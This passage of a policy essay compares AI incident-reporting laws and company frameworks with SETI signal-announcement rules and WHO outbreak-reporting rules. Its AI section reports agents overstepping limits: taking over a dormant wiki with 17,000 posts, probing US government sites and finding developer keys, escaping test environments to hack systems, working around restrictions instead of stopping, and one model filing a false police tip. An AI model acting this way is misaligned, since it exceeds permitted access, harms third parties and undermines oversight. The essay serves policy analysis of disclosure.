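The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for a single violation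 would be $1 million, or 0.002% of that revenue.

| Duty | What starts it | Who must hear | Deadline | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | An incident, usually one involving death, injury or catastrophic damage | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, urgent report | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
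| SB 53, internal-use summary | The calendar; the summary may include capability findings | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 notice | A capability, presumed from computing power | European Commission | Two weeks | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
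| EU Code, incident report | An incident | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As above, under the Act |
| EU Code, Model Report | Release in the EU; the report includes capability findings | AI Office | By release, with a possible extension | As above, under the Act |

### A proposal for reporting capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* was a 2024 attempt to fill this gap. It calls for developers to warn the government before the public, an idea loosely adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws.

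Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The developer is then the "finder". An outside researcher could also be a finder, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that developers set up a way to receive reports from outside. The finder sends its evidence to a coordinator, a single US government office that collects and sorts the reports. The coordinator passes the serious ones to a working group of agencies responsible for that kind of danger, with one agency in the lead.

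Those agencies are the main defenders. They check how bad the problem is and work to reduce it before the public hears about it. In this example, they might warn the utilities and work with the developer to use the model to find flaws in the same control systems, so that engineers can fix them. Companies that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records of who is using it.

The US government has few arrangements for being told about dangerous AI capabilities. In 2024 an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, found that companies and the government still had no standing channel for exchanging classified information about AI threats. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave agencies 120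 days to build partnerships with companies, but she thought it focused too much on cyberattacks and relied on ad hoc arrangements. She was more worried about biology, where the government and developers had no established way to share information at all.

The companies are further along. OpenAI has an incident response plan, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes part in voluntary information sharing and testing. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, called Project Glasswing, gave some defenders a head start, though Anthropic chose which ones.

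A coordinator would not be enough if companies were afraid to report to it. Hersman points out that US export controls restrict the sharing of information that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that passes on a detailed finding could face fines or even criminal charges, so it is safer for the developer to say nothing. The 2024 proposal acknowledges another limitation, which is that it assumes good tests of dangerous capabilities exist or will soon. A coordinator cannot do much with a finding that nobody knows how to verify.

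### How long it took

OpenAI was much slower to disclose what it calls the wiki incident than the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026, its agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack.

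OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, like others it had already shared, rather than as a security incident. It said neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code, which sets reporting deadlines, but conceded that a dormant wiki full of posts by agents did not fit the Code's categories cleanly. The concession is fair, although the 17,000 posts might count as harm to property.

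OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish reporting standards within weeks, but only after outsiders had exposed the wiki. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with the six incident reports and the deadlines of six and twelve business days. The standards are voluntary, but they cover strange or worrying behaviour that harms nobody, which the laws mostly leave out.

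Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys that gave access to government data, but gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the agencies. The research group Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI did not say when it had first learned of these incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met its new deadlines.

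Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a burdensome step that no reporting law required.

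In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Part of that delay was in detection, which none of the reporting deadlines would have shortened, because they start only when a developer discovers an incident or identifies its model's role. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident and reports it 15 days later, it tells California 75 days after the event and has still complied in full. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. The EU's Code partly corrects this by having signatories look for incidents in police and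 media reports, social media posts and research papers. Even so, as KQED points out, the developers that had disclosed no escapes by July may still have had some.

### What governments did once they knew

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government was responding to a narrow jailbreak that did not work in general. It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman called the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, and thought the government's approach seemed punitive and arbitrary.

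On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to talks with the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. She described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request was not an order, but the government had just taken Anthropic's models offline, so refusing would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI.

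Both interventions could make companies less willing to share what they find. If reporting a dangerous capability can lead to an unpredictable shutdown, a developer has a good reason to test less or say less. To address this, Hersman proposes a permanent centre for exchanging threat information, with rules against using what companies share to punish them. Those rules would probably bring in more reports, but they would be difficult to defend the first time a report showed that the company had been reckless.

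International responses have been weaker. In September 2026, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's account mentions no deadline, channel or definition of a danger, and Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The agreement does not require companies to report anything, though it may matter if officials build on it.

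Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is voluntary, and companies have yet to show how they will act on it when an alert would embarrass them.

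Of the bodies discussed here, only the European Commission is preparing to enforce an existing legal duty. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's deadlines do not apply to a model during the months when its developer is most likely to discover what it can do.

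## Have astronomers followed their rules for announcing a signal?

Laws on reporting AI dangers are new, but astronomers have had rules for announcing the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence since 1989. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signs of technology beyond Earth, such as radio signals too narrow in frequency for any known natural source to produce. Nobody has made a confirmed discovery yet, but a few signals looked promising for hours or months before turning out to be false alarms. How astronomers handled them is a partial test of the rules.

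### The 1989 rules and their revisions

Astronomers' rules for announcing a signal are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). A commission of the International Astronomical Union also accepted them. False alarms had happened before astronomers agreed on the rules, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting `E.T.' Fraud* welcomed the rules as a guard against people who might exploit a false alarm for attention.

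An astronomer who thinks they have found a signal must first check that another civilisation is the most plausible explanation. They then inform their national authorities and the other organisations that have signed up to the rules, so that those organisations can look for the signal from other sites. Nobody may make a public announcement until the astronomers know whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the discoverer alerts astronomers worldwide and the UN Secretary-General, shares the data, and has the right to make the first public announcement. Nobody may send a reply before "appropriate international consultations".

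The academy revised the rules in Prague on 30 September 2010. The new text, reproduced in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, dropped the duty to inform national authorities. Under the revised rules, astronomers should avoid "premature disclosures" but also answer journalists promptly and honestly. It is hard to do both when a journalist asks about a signal still under study. The revision also made the rule on replies stricter, requiring the consent of a broadly representative body such as the UN.

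The current version, dated 1 June 2026, is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. It covers lasers, waste heat and alien artefacts as well as radio signals. Researchers may decline interviews, and their employers are asked to protect them. The declaration no longer bans premature disclosure. Astronomers still need not reveal their checks before confirming a discovery, but they may discuss them to dispel rumours. If a publicly reported candidate proves false, they should promptly say so.

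The drafters disagreed most about replying to a signal. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes one draft that was stricter than the 2010 text and a later one that was looser. The final text requires astronomers to wait for the outcome of consultations before replying, but no longer mentions consent. If the consultations ended in deadlock, an astronomer could argue that the ban on replying had lapsed. The academy has never settled how the consultations should work. It promised a separate agreement on this in 1989, produced a draft in 1995, and promised an agreement again in 2026.

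None of these texts binds anyone. The SETI League (2010) acknowledged this when it became the first organisation to endorse the 2010 version. In 2026 the academy stopped asking organisations to sign, preferring to treat the rules as the shared responsibility of the whole field. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers had been involved in the update. According to Garrett and colleagues, roughly that many people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 filled in the form.

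### Pulsars, 1967

Radio astronomers at Cambridge detected a possible alien signal 22 years before there were any rules for announcing one. Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student, first noticed the source in August 1967. In late November the group's new telescope recorded short pulses from it, about 1.3 seconds apart, coming from a fixed point among the stars. No known object behaved like this, and the group nicknamed it LGM, for "little green men".

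*The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) reconstructs what they did next. They looked for man-made interference and observed the source with a second telescope. Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, then spent several weeks timing the pulses. A transmitter on a planet would move towards and away from Earth as the planet circled its star, which would slightly change the spacing of the pulses. Hewish found no such change. Bell found a second source, and by early January the group had dropped the idea of aliens. The sources were pulsars, the spinning remains of dead stars.

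On 21 December, before they knew this, Hewish and the head of the group, Martin Ryle, discussed what to do if the signal was artificial. Hewish recalled that they thought of going to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. He also recalled Ryle saying, half in jest, that they should burn the records, because somebody would want to reply and the aliens might invade. Bell, now Jocelyn Bell Burnell, disputes this. She says the alien explanation was always a joke and that the two men were discussing how to publish. Penny sides with Hewish. Hewish's main account dates from 2008, but letters and talks from nearer the time support parts of it.

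The group kept its secret so well that an astronomer in the office next to Hewish's heard nothing until a seminar on 20 February 1968, four days before the paper appeared. But the group routinely said nothing about new results until a journal had accepted them, partly to keep rivals from publishing first.

### Green Bank, 1997

In late June 1997 the SETI Institute's Project Phoenix picked up a narrow signal with a telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia. The signal vanished when the telescope pointed away from the target star and returned when it pointed back. The team normally used a second antenna in Georgia for checking, but it was out of service.

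*Aliens on Line 1*, an Air & Space article by Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, describes team members reading the 1989 rules during the night. They considered asking a telescope in Europe or Australia to take over when the star set, but weren't confident enough in the signal. The next morning a New York Times reporter called to ask about it. In *Media Reaction to a SETI Success*, Shostak (1997) suspected that the news had spread through an innocuous phone call between institute staff and someone outside. He told the reporter that the team was checking a promising candidate. Within hours a colleague had traced the signal to SOHO, a solar research satellite about a million miles away, and the newspaper ran no story.

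The team followed the rules, which required it to alert other observers before any public announcement but set no earlier deadline for doing so. The story stayed out of the Times only because the team found the satellite so quickly. Shostak wrote that if the signal had held up, he would have told the reporter that another observatory was checking it, and the Times would have published.

He had seen something similar the year before, when NASA planned a press conference about possible fossils in a Martian meteorite. The story leaked, and while the scientists who had done the work kept to their embargo, outsiders who knew less about the discovery, Shostak among them, explained it on television.

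### HD 164595, 2015–16

A Russian team kept quiet for much longer. On 15 May 2015 it recorded a burst of radio waves from the direction of HD 164595, a sunlike star 94 light-years away. Smithsonian magazine's *So You've Heard a Potential Alien Signal* (2016) reports that the team observed the star 39 times, saw the burst only once, and spent a year estimating the background noise. It emailed other SETI researchers in late August 2016. A blog published the news on 27 August, according to Science News' *Radio signal probably not from extraterrestrials* (2016).

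Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, pointed the Green Bank Telescope at the star the next day and found nothing. On 31 August the Russian observatory announced that the signal's "most probable" origin was terrestrial, as *'Alien' Signal Had Earthly Cause, Russian Scientists Say* reported.

Under the 2010 rules, discoverers were supposed to work with other investigators and arrange observations by a second facility or organisation. Shostak complained that the team had not sought the confirmation that "both practice and protocol" required, according to Fox News' *'Strong signal' detected from 94 light-years away*. Observing with a second telescope in the same week would have been far more useful than looking 15 months later, because failing to see a one-off burst after that long proves little.

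The Russians could reasonably argue that a single burst hardly counted as a suspected detection. Eric Korpela, who ran another search, said his project had seen millions of similar signals. The rules do not define how good the evidence must be before a discoverer has to call in others. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap when the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

### BLC1, 2019–21

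The most convincing candidate signal of recent years went unnoticed in an archive for 18 months. On 29 April 2019, the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded a very narrow signal while observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri* reports that Shane Smith, an intern working with Breakthrough Listen, found it in late October 2020. The signal lasted about five hours, and its frequency drifted as if the transmitter were moving. It seemed to be absent when the telescope pointed elsewhere. The team named it BLC1.

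*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tested the signal. They asked the Australian regulator about transmitters at that frequency, and it had none on record. They worked out how signals from cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes would drift, and none matched. They observed the star again on three days in November 2020 and repeated the original session on its second anniversary, but the signal did not come back. They then searched for similar signals and found dozens, at frequencies related to those of common electronic oscillators. BLC1 was a blend of local radio interference that happened to come and go in step with the telescope's movements.

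The Guardian reported the possible signal from Proxima Centauri on 18 December 2020, ten months before the Breakthrough Listen team published its analysis. The SETI Institute's *Did Proxima Centauri Just Call to Say Hello* (2020) attributed the leak to a Breakthrough Listen scientist. Pete Worden, who runs the organisation behind the search, told the space journalist Leonard David that this had been its first "red-alert process" and had mostly worked. He said a leak was unsurprising with about 20 people on the team.

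The leak did little obvious harm. The scientists immediately told reporters that the signal was almost certainly human in origin, and Worden put the chance at 99.9%. They then kept analysing the signal and published a negative result.

### Checking against secrecy

Astronomers have been much better at checking signals than at keeping them secret, and thorough checking makes secrecy harder because it involves more people. If each person who knows about a signal has a 5% chance of leaking it before the analysis is finished, five people would keep the secret 77% of the time, but 20 people would only 36% of the time. The Cambridge group and the Russian team both kept quiet for months, and neither had asked an outside group to confirm its signal. An AI developer that brings in outside testers faces the same trade-off, and a leak might also help attackers.

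The academy seems to have accepted this. Michael Garrett, lead author of the 2026 rules, told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that secrecy is difficult even in a small group and that the first detection of gravitational waves had leaked too. Dropping the ban on premature disclosure after it had failed was a sensible correction, and no discovery was pending that anyone could have exploited because of the change.

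Checking is also the step astronomers would probably take without any rules. A false claim to have found aliens could ruin a career, while waiting does little harm because astronomers can still observe the star a month later. Shostak concluded from the events of 1997 that nobody needs a protocol to know that they should check a signal.

The steps that require the most sacrifice from a discoverer come after confirmation, and no astronomer has reached them. The discoverer would have to share the data while other teams raced to interpret it, and refrain from replying even though someone else might be preparing to. In these cases, no rival stood to gain much from a team's caution, whereas a competing AI company might. No government tried to interfere either. In 1997, nobody from the Pentagon or the White House called. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) quotes the physicist Paul Davies, then chair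 of the academy's advisory group on detections, calling governments "completely indifferent".

Davies also noted that nothing prevents an astronomer from going straight to the press. Garrett expects the discoverer to be someone who was looking for something else and may never have read the rules. The rules also don't cover messages sent before a detection, so anyone eager to make contact can send one without breaking them. The American astronomer Frank Drake sent one in 1974, and Ryle wrote to him to complain that it was "very hazardous".

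| Step | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signal first | Done thoroughly in 1997 and for BLC1; no outside check of HD 164595 for 15 months | Kept when it cost little; kept in part for HD 164595 |
| Keep quiet until the checks are finished | A reporter heard within a day in 1997; BLC1 reached the press ten months early | Kept in part in 1997; broken for BLC1 |
| Tell the UN and release the data on a confirmed signal | No confirmed signal | Never tested |
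| Send no reply without consultation | Nothing to reply to | Never tested |

These grades do not cover astronomers' separate procedure for warning of dangerous asteroids.

### Would a government try to keep a signal for itself?

In 2020 Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued that governments would take an interest in a real detection. An older civilisation might reveal science so valuable that a single country could use it to dominate the rest. By their count only about a dozen telescopes could send and receive such messages, so a government might try to seize control of the communication. It might do so merely because it believed a monopoly was possible, or feared that a rival believed it. The 1989 rules would not stop this, since they are voluntary and apply to scientists. Wisian and Traphagan recommended giving observatories security similar to that of nuclear plants, and protecting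 the scientists and their families.

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) replied in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that this danger would arise only if many unlikely conditions were all met. The signal would have to come from a nearby star, contain a message that people could understand, and reveal physics advanced enough to be decisive but simple enough to use at once. Medieval scholars, for example, could not have used a textbook on nuclear weapons.

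They also thought that a monopoly would be nearly impossible to maintain. Searching for an unknown signal takes a large and versatile telescope, but once astronomers know where to point and which frequency to use, a much simpler dish is usually enough. Wright and colleagues estimated that such a project would cost tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Even the nearest star is four light-years away, so a reply to any message would take at least eight years. For most of the stars astronomers search, it would take 400 years or more, which gives other countries plenty of time to build their own equipment.

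Wright and colleagues also warned that fences and secrecy could convince other governments that an observatory was hiding something. They recommended publishing data as soon as possible and teaching officials how SETI works. Their case against a lasting monopoly is strong. They accept that a government's mistaken belief in one is a real danger, but their answer to it is less persuasive, because a leader acting in the first few days may not wait for an astronomer's explanation. If Wisian and Traphagan are right about how governments would react, the academy did well in 2010 to drop the duty to inform national authorities, since that duty would have given one government a head start.

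### A similar institute for AI

In 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed using SETI as a model for preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (2023) had already compared fears of an AI catastrophe to fears of an alien invasion, treating both as hypothetical. Castro's *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios* suggested creating an institute to agree on the signs of AGI, develop tests for it, and write rules for what researchers should do if they find it. Companies would report results voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report researchers who hid them. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) presented the idea to senators that December and added that the rules should cover whom to notify and how.

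Part of this proposal would have been useful when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and welcomed people to "the AGI era". There was still no generally accepted test for judging that claim, and an outside body with an agreed definition could have helped. But Castro also wrote that existing models were not the ones provoking fears of catastrophe, and OpenAI has since rated a model Critical for what it can do to computer systems. That danger depends little on whether Astra counts as AGI, so an institute that waited for AGI could have missed it.

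The comparison with SETI also fails because astronomers find a signal, whereas developers build a model and can stop building it. The SETI rules have no equivalent of the promise to pause training, which is the most expensive promise AI companies make.

The biggest difference between astronomy and AI is who can check a claim. Any astronomer with a suitable telescope can look at Proxima Centauri, and Breakthrough Listen needed nobody's permission to observe HD 164595. An unreleased model runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could report nothing and refuse access, and the institute would have to rely on a whistleblower to learn that there was anything to test.

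## Do governments report dangerous outbreaks when they must?

A government with a new disease in its hospitals is in much the same position as an AI developer with a dangerous unreleased model. Each usually learns of the danger first, outsiders need its permission to look, and telling them can be expensive. But governments have a broad legal duty to report under the International Health Regulations, which they adopted in 2005 through the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The Regulations took effect on 15 June 2007 and cover 196 countries.

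Under international health rules, countries agree to report outbreaks quickly, and in return other countries agree not to restrict travel and trade more than they need to. If countries break that second promise, a government that expects excessive restrictions has a reason not to report an outbreak. Economists have modelled this choice formally.

### From first report to international emergency

Each government has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), they must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the event "may constitute" an international emergency, which is a low threshold.

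Governments must report four diseases in all circumstances, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. These are smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer the four questions in Annex 2:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
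4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough, so 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers require the government to notify WHO.

Suppose the health ministry of an island country hears at 9 a.m. on Monday that 14 people in a port town have severe pneumonia. Three have died, one of them a nurse, and tests for the usual causes are negative. Officials have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to finish their assessment. The impact is serious, because people are dying and a health worker has caught the disease. The event is also unusual, because nobody knows the cause. Officials don't yet know whether the disease will spread abroad, but they already have two yes answers, so they must notify WHO by 9 a.m. on Thursday at the latest.

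If the island depends on cruise ships, a minister might want to delay reporting for fear that the ships will stop coming. Under Annex 2, that fear is a reason to report, because it means officials answer yes to a third question.

The minister could delay most easily by prolonging the assessment. The 24 hours for reporting begin only when officials have finished it, and the 48-hour limit on the assessment appears in an annex about the capacities that countries must build. The minister could order more laboratory tests and say on Friday that the assessment is still under way. OpenAI's process for confirming a dangerous capability could be delayed in the same way because it has no deadline.

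WHO can also act before a government reports an outbreak, by asking it to verify unofficial reports from sources such as newspapers or doctors' mailing lists. The government has 24 hours to reply and send what it knows. If it turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is grave enough, WHO may share the information it has with other countries. When a government reports an event itself, WHO generally keeps the details from other countries until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that local control is likely to fail. A government can therefore report an uncertain finding without immediately telling its trading partners.

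WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The director-general also issues non-binding recommendations.

### SARS and the old rules

Governments wrote these rules because of SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus. It killed nearly 800 people worldwide. The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. China first reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, with 305 cases and five deaths, and did not let WHO's experts into Guangdong until April. That month a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing had far more cases than officials had admitted. The government then dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor.

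China concealed a great deal about the SARS outbreak, but it probably broke no international rule by not reporting the first cases, because the old international health regulations by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Secrecy also failed to protect the economy. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, and that SARS cost the world economy an estimated $40 billion.

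### Mexico in 2009 and West Africa in 2014

The new Regulations had their first big test in April 2009. WHO noticed unofficial reports of a respiratory outbreak in the Mexican state of Veracruz and asked Mexico about them on 11 April. Mexico confirmed the outbreak the next day. It sent samples abroad, and on 23 April a Canadian laboratory found a new influenza virus in them. Two days later WHO declared its first international emergency. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that critics accused WHO of causing unnecessary fear, and that several countries did not follow its advice.

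Argentina and Cuba stopped flights from Mexico, and other countries banned its pork, although WHO said that pork was safe to eat. Mexico's openness later in April is stronger evidence that governments report dangerous outbreaks than its quick reply on 12 April. On 12 April nobody knew yet that the virus was new, but by later in the month the harm to Mexico's travel and trade was clear.

In West Africa, much of the delay in responding to Ebola came before any government knew it had the disease, and much of the rest came from WHO. The first patient, a two-year-old boy in Guinea, fell ill on 28 December 2013, according to Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*. Guinea identified the disease and notified WHO in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months later. The outbreak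 killed over 11,000 people, and *A Critical Appraisal* cites later reviews that found better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of those deaths.

*The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* puts part of the blame on governments that still had not built systems to detect and report outbreaks, though the deadline for doing so was the end of 2012. A country cannot report a disease that its clinics have not recognised. The Regulations also set no overall deadline for WHO to declare an emergency, so a government could report on time and still wait months for an international response.

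### COVID-19

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. According to a 2021 chronology by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the request of WHO's member states, Wuhan's health authority sent hospitals two urgent notices on 30 December. The notices soon leaked, and the authority made a public statement on 31 December. WHO found out about the outbreak from open sources. It asked China for information on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January with details of 44 cases.

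China's reply was about a day late. More importantly, a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause already met two of the criteria in Annex 2, so China should have notified WHO without being asked. Meanwhile, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease.

China was slower still to share the genome, which other countries needed to make tests and vaccines. Under the Regulations, governments that have notified WHO of an outbreak should keep sending it the information they have, including laboratory results where possible. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the authorities restricted publication. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its sequence on 5 January, and a colleague in Australia, Edward Holmes, posted it online on 11 January without official approval. China shared sequences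 with WHO the following day. The authorities also ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting. If so, WHO's declaration came about a week late, in addition to the several weeks China had already lost.

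### Omicron

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. Its scientists had found the variant in samples taken earlier that month, and they announced it on 25 November. That evening Britain said it would halt flights from six southern African countries. The European Union, the United States and others announced restrictions the next day. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these governments were punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

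South Africa had good reason to expect travel bans when it reported Omicron, because Britain had banned travellers from the country less than a year earlier, within days of its announcing the Beta variant. Omicron is therefore the clearest example of a government reporting promptly despite foreseeable harm to itself. The variant would soon have become known anyway, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had already uploaded sequences of it, but South Africa could easily have let somebody else draw attention to it.

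The bans also came too late to keep Omicron out of Europe. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant.

### Measuring the delays

In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) studied 347 outbreaks reported in WHO's bulletins. Half took more than 20 days to discover, and half took more than 32 days to reach the public. After the Regulations took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. An outbreak that was not yet public was 18% more likely to be made public on any given day, but that difference could easily have been chance.

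Governments therefore seem to have become better at finding outbreaks, but not clearly more willing to talk about them. The Regulations may not have caused the improvement in discovery. When Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after different years, they found the largest improvement at 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. By then, SARS had already frightened governments, and the internet was making outbreaks easier to spot. But governments adopted the Regulations in May 2005, and some may have started preparing at once.

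Their figures also hint at deliberate delay. The median outbreak took 17 days to discover and 23 to reach the public in the most democratic quarter of countries, compared with 10 days and more than 32 in the least democratic quarter. Kluberg and colleagues did not consider the overall pattern noteworthy, and the samples are small. Still, poor laboratories cannot explain why the least democratic countries took longer to announce outbreaks despite discovering them faster.

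The study doesn't measure compliance directly, because it tracks public announcements, and a government's notification to WHO may stay confidential. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* has a similar limitation. It compared 322 reports from 2003 to 2009 and found that ProMED-mail, an email service that circulates news of outbreaks, published on average four days before WHO. WHO's own checking probably caused some of that gap.

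Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) addressed motive more directly, using data on the timing of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014. She found that governments' unwillingness to report caused delays, beyond any caused by an inability to detect disease. If she is right, better laboratories would solve only part of the problem.

The best evidence on incentives comes from before the Regulations. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly concentrated its checks on travellers from countries with meningitis. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many pilgrims. In the following years, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier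 trend.

In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic. The share of countries reporting cases then rose by about six percentage points a year relative to the same trend. Measles reports showed no such swings. The fall after 1987 was steepest in countries outside Africa's "meningitis belt", where a government could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

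The evidence that the vaccine scheme increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rules reduced it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to about three points and became statistically weak, while the estimated rise stayed about the same. However, the scheme also introduced standard methods for reporting meningitis, which may explain part of the rise. The researchers warn that such data cannot prove cause and effect.

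Delays can also start below the national government. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), one field epidemiologist recalled investigating cholera in a municipality that did not want to declare an outbreak because it was a tourist destination. If a mayor keeps quiet about an outbreak, the national government could report it weeks late while still meeting its own 24-hour deadline.

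### The other half of the bargain

Under Article 43 of the Regulations, a country may restrict travel more than WHO recommends only if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would protect it equally well. If its measures significantly interfere with travel, it must also report them to WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons.

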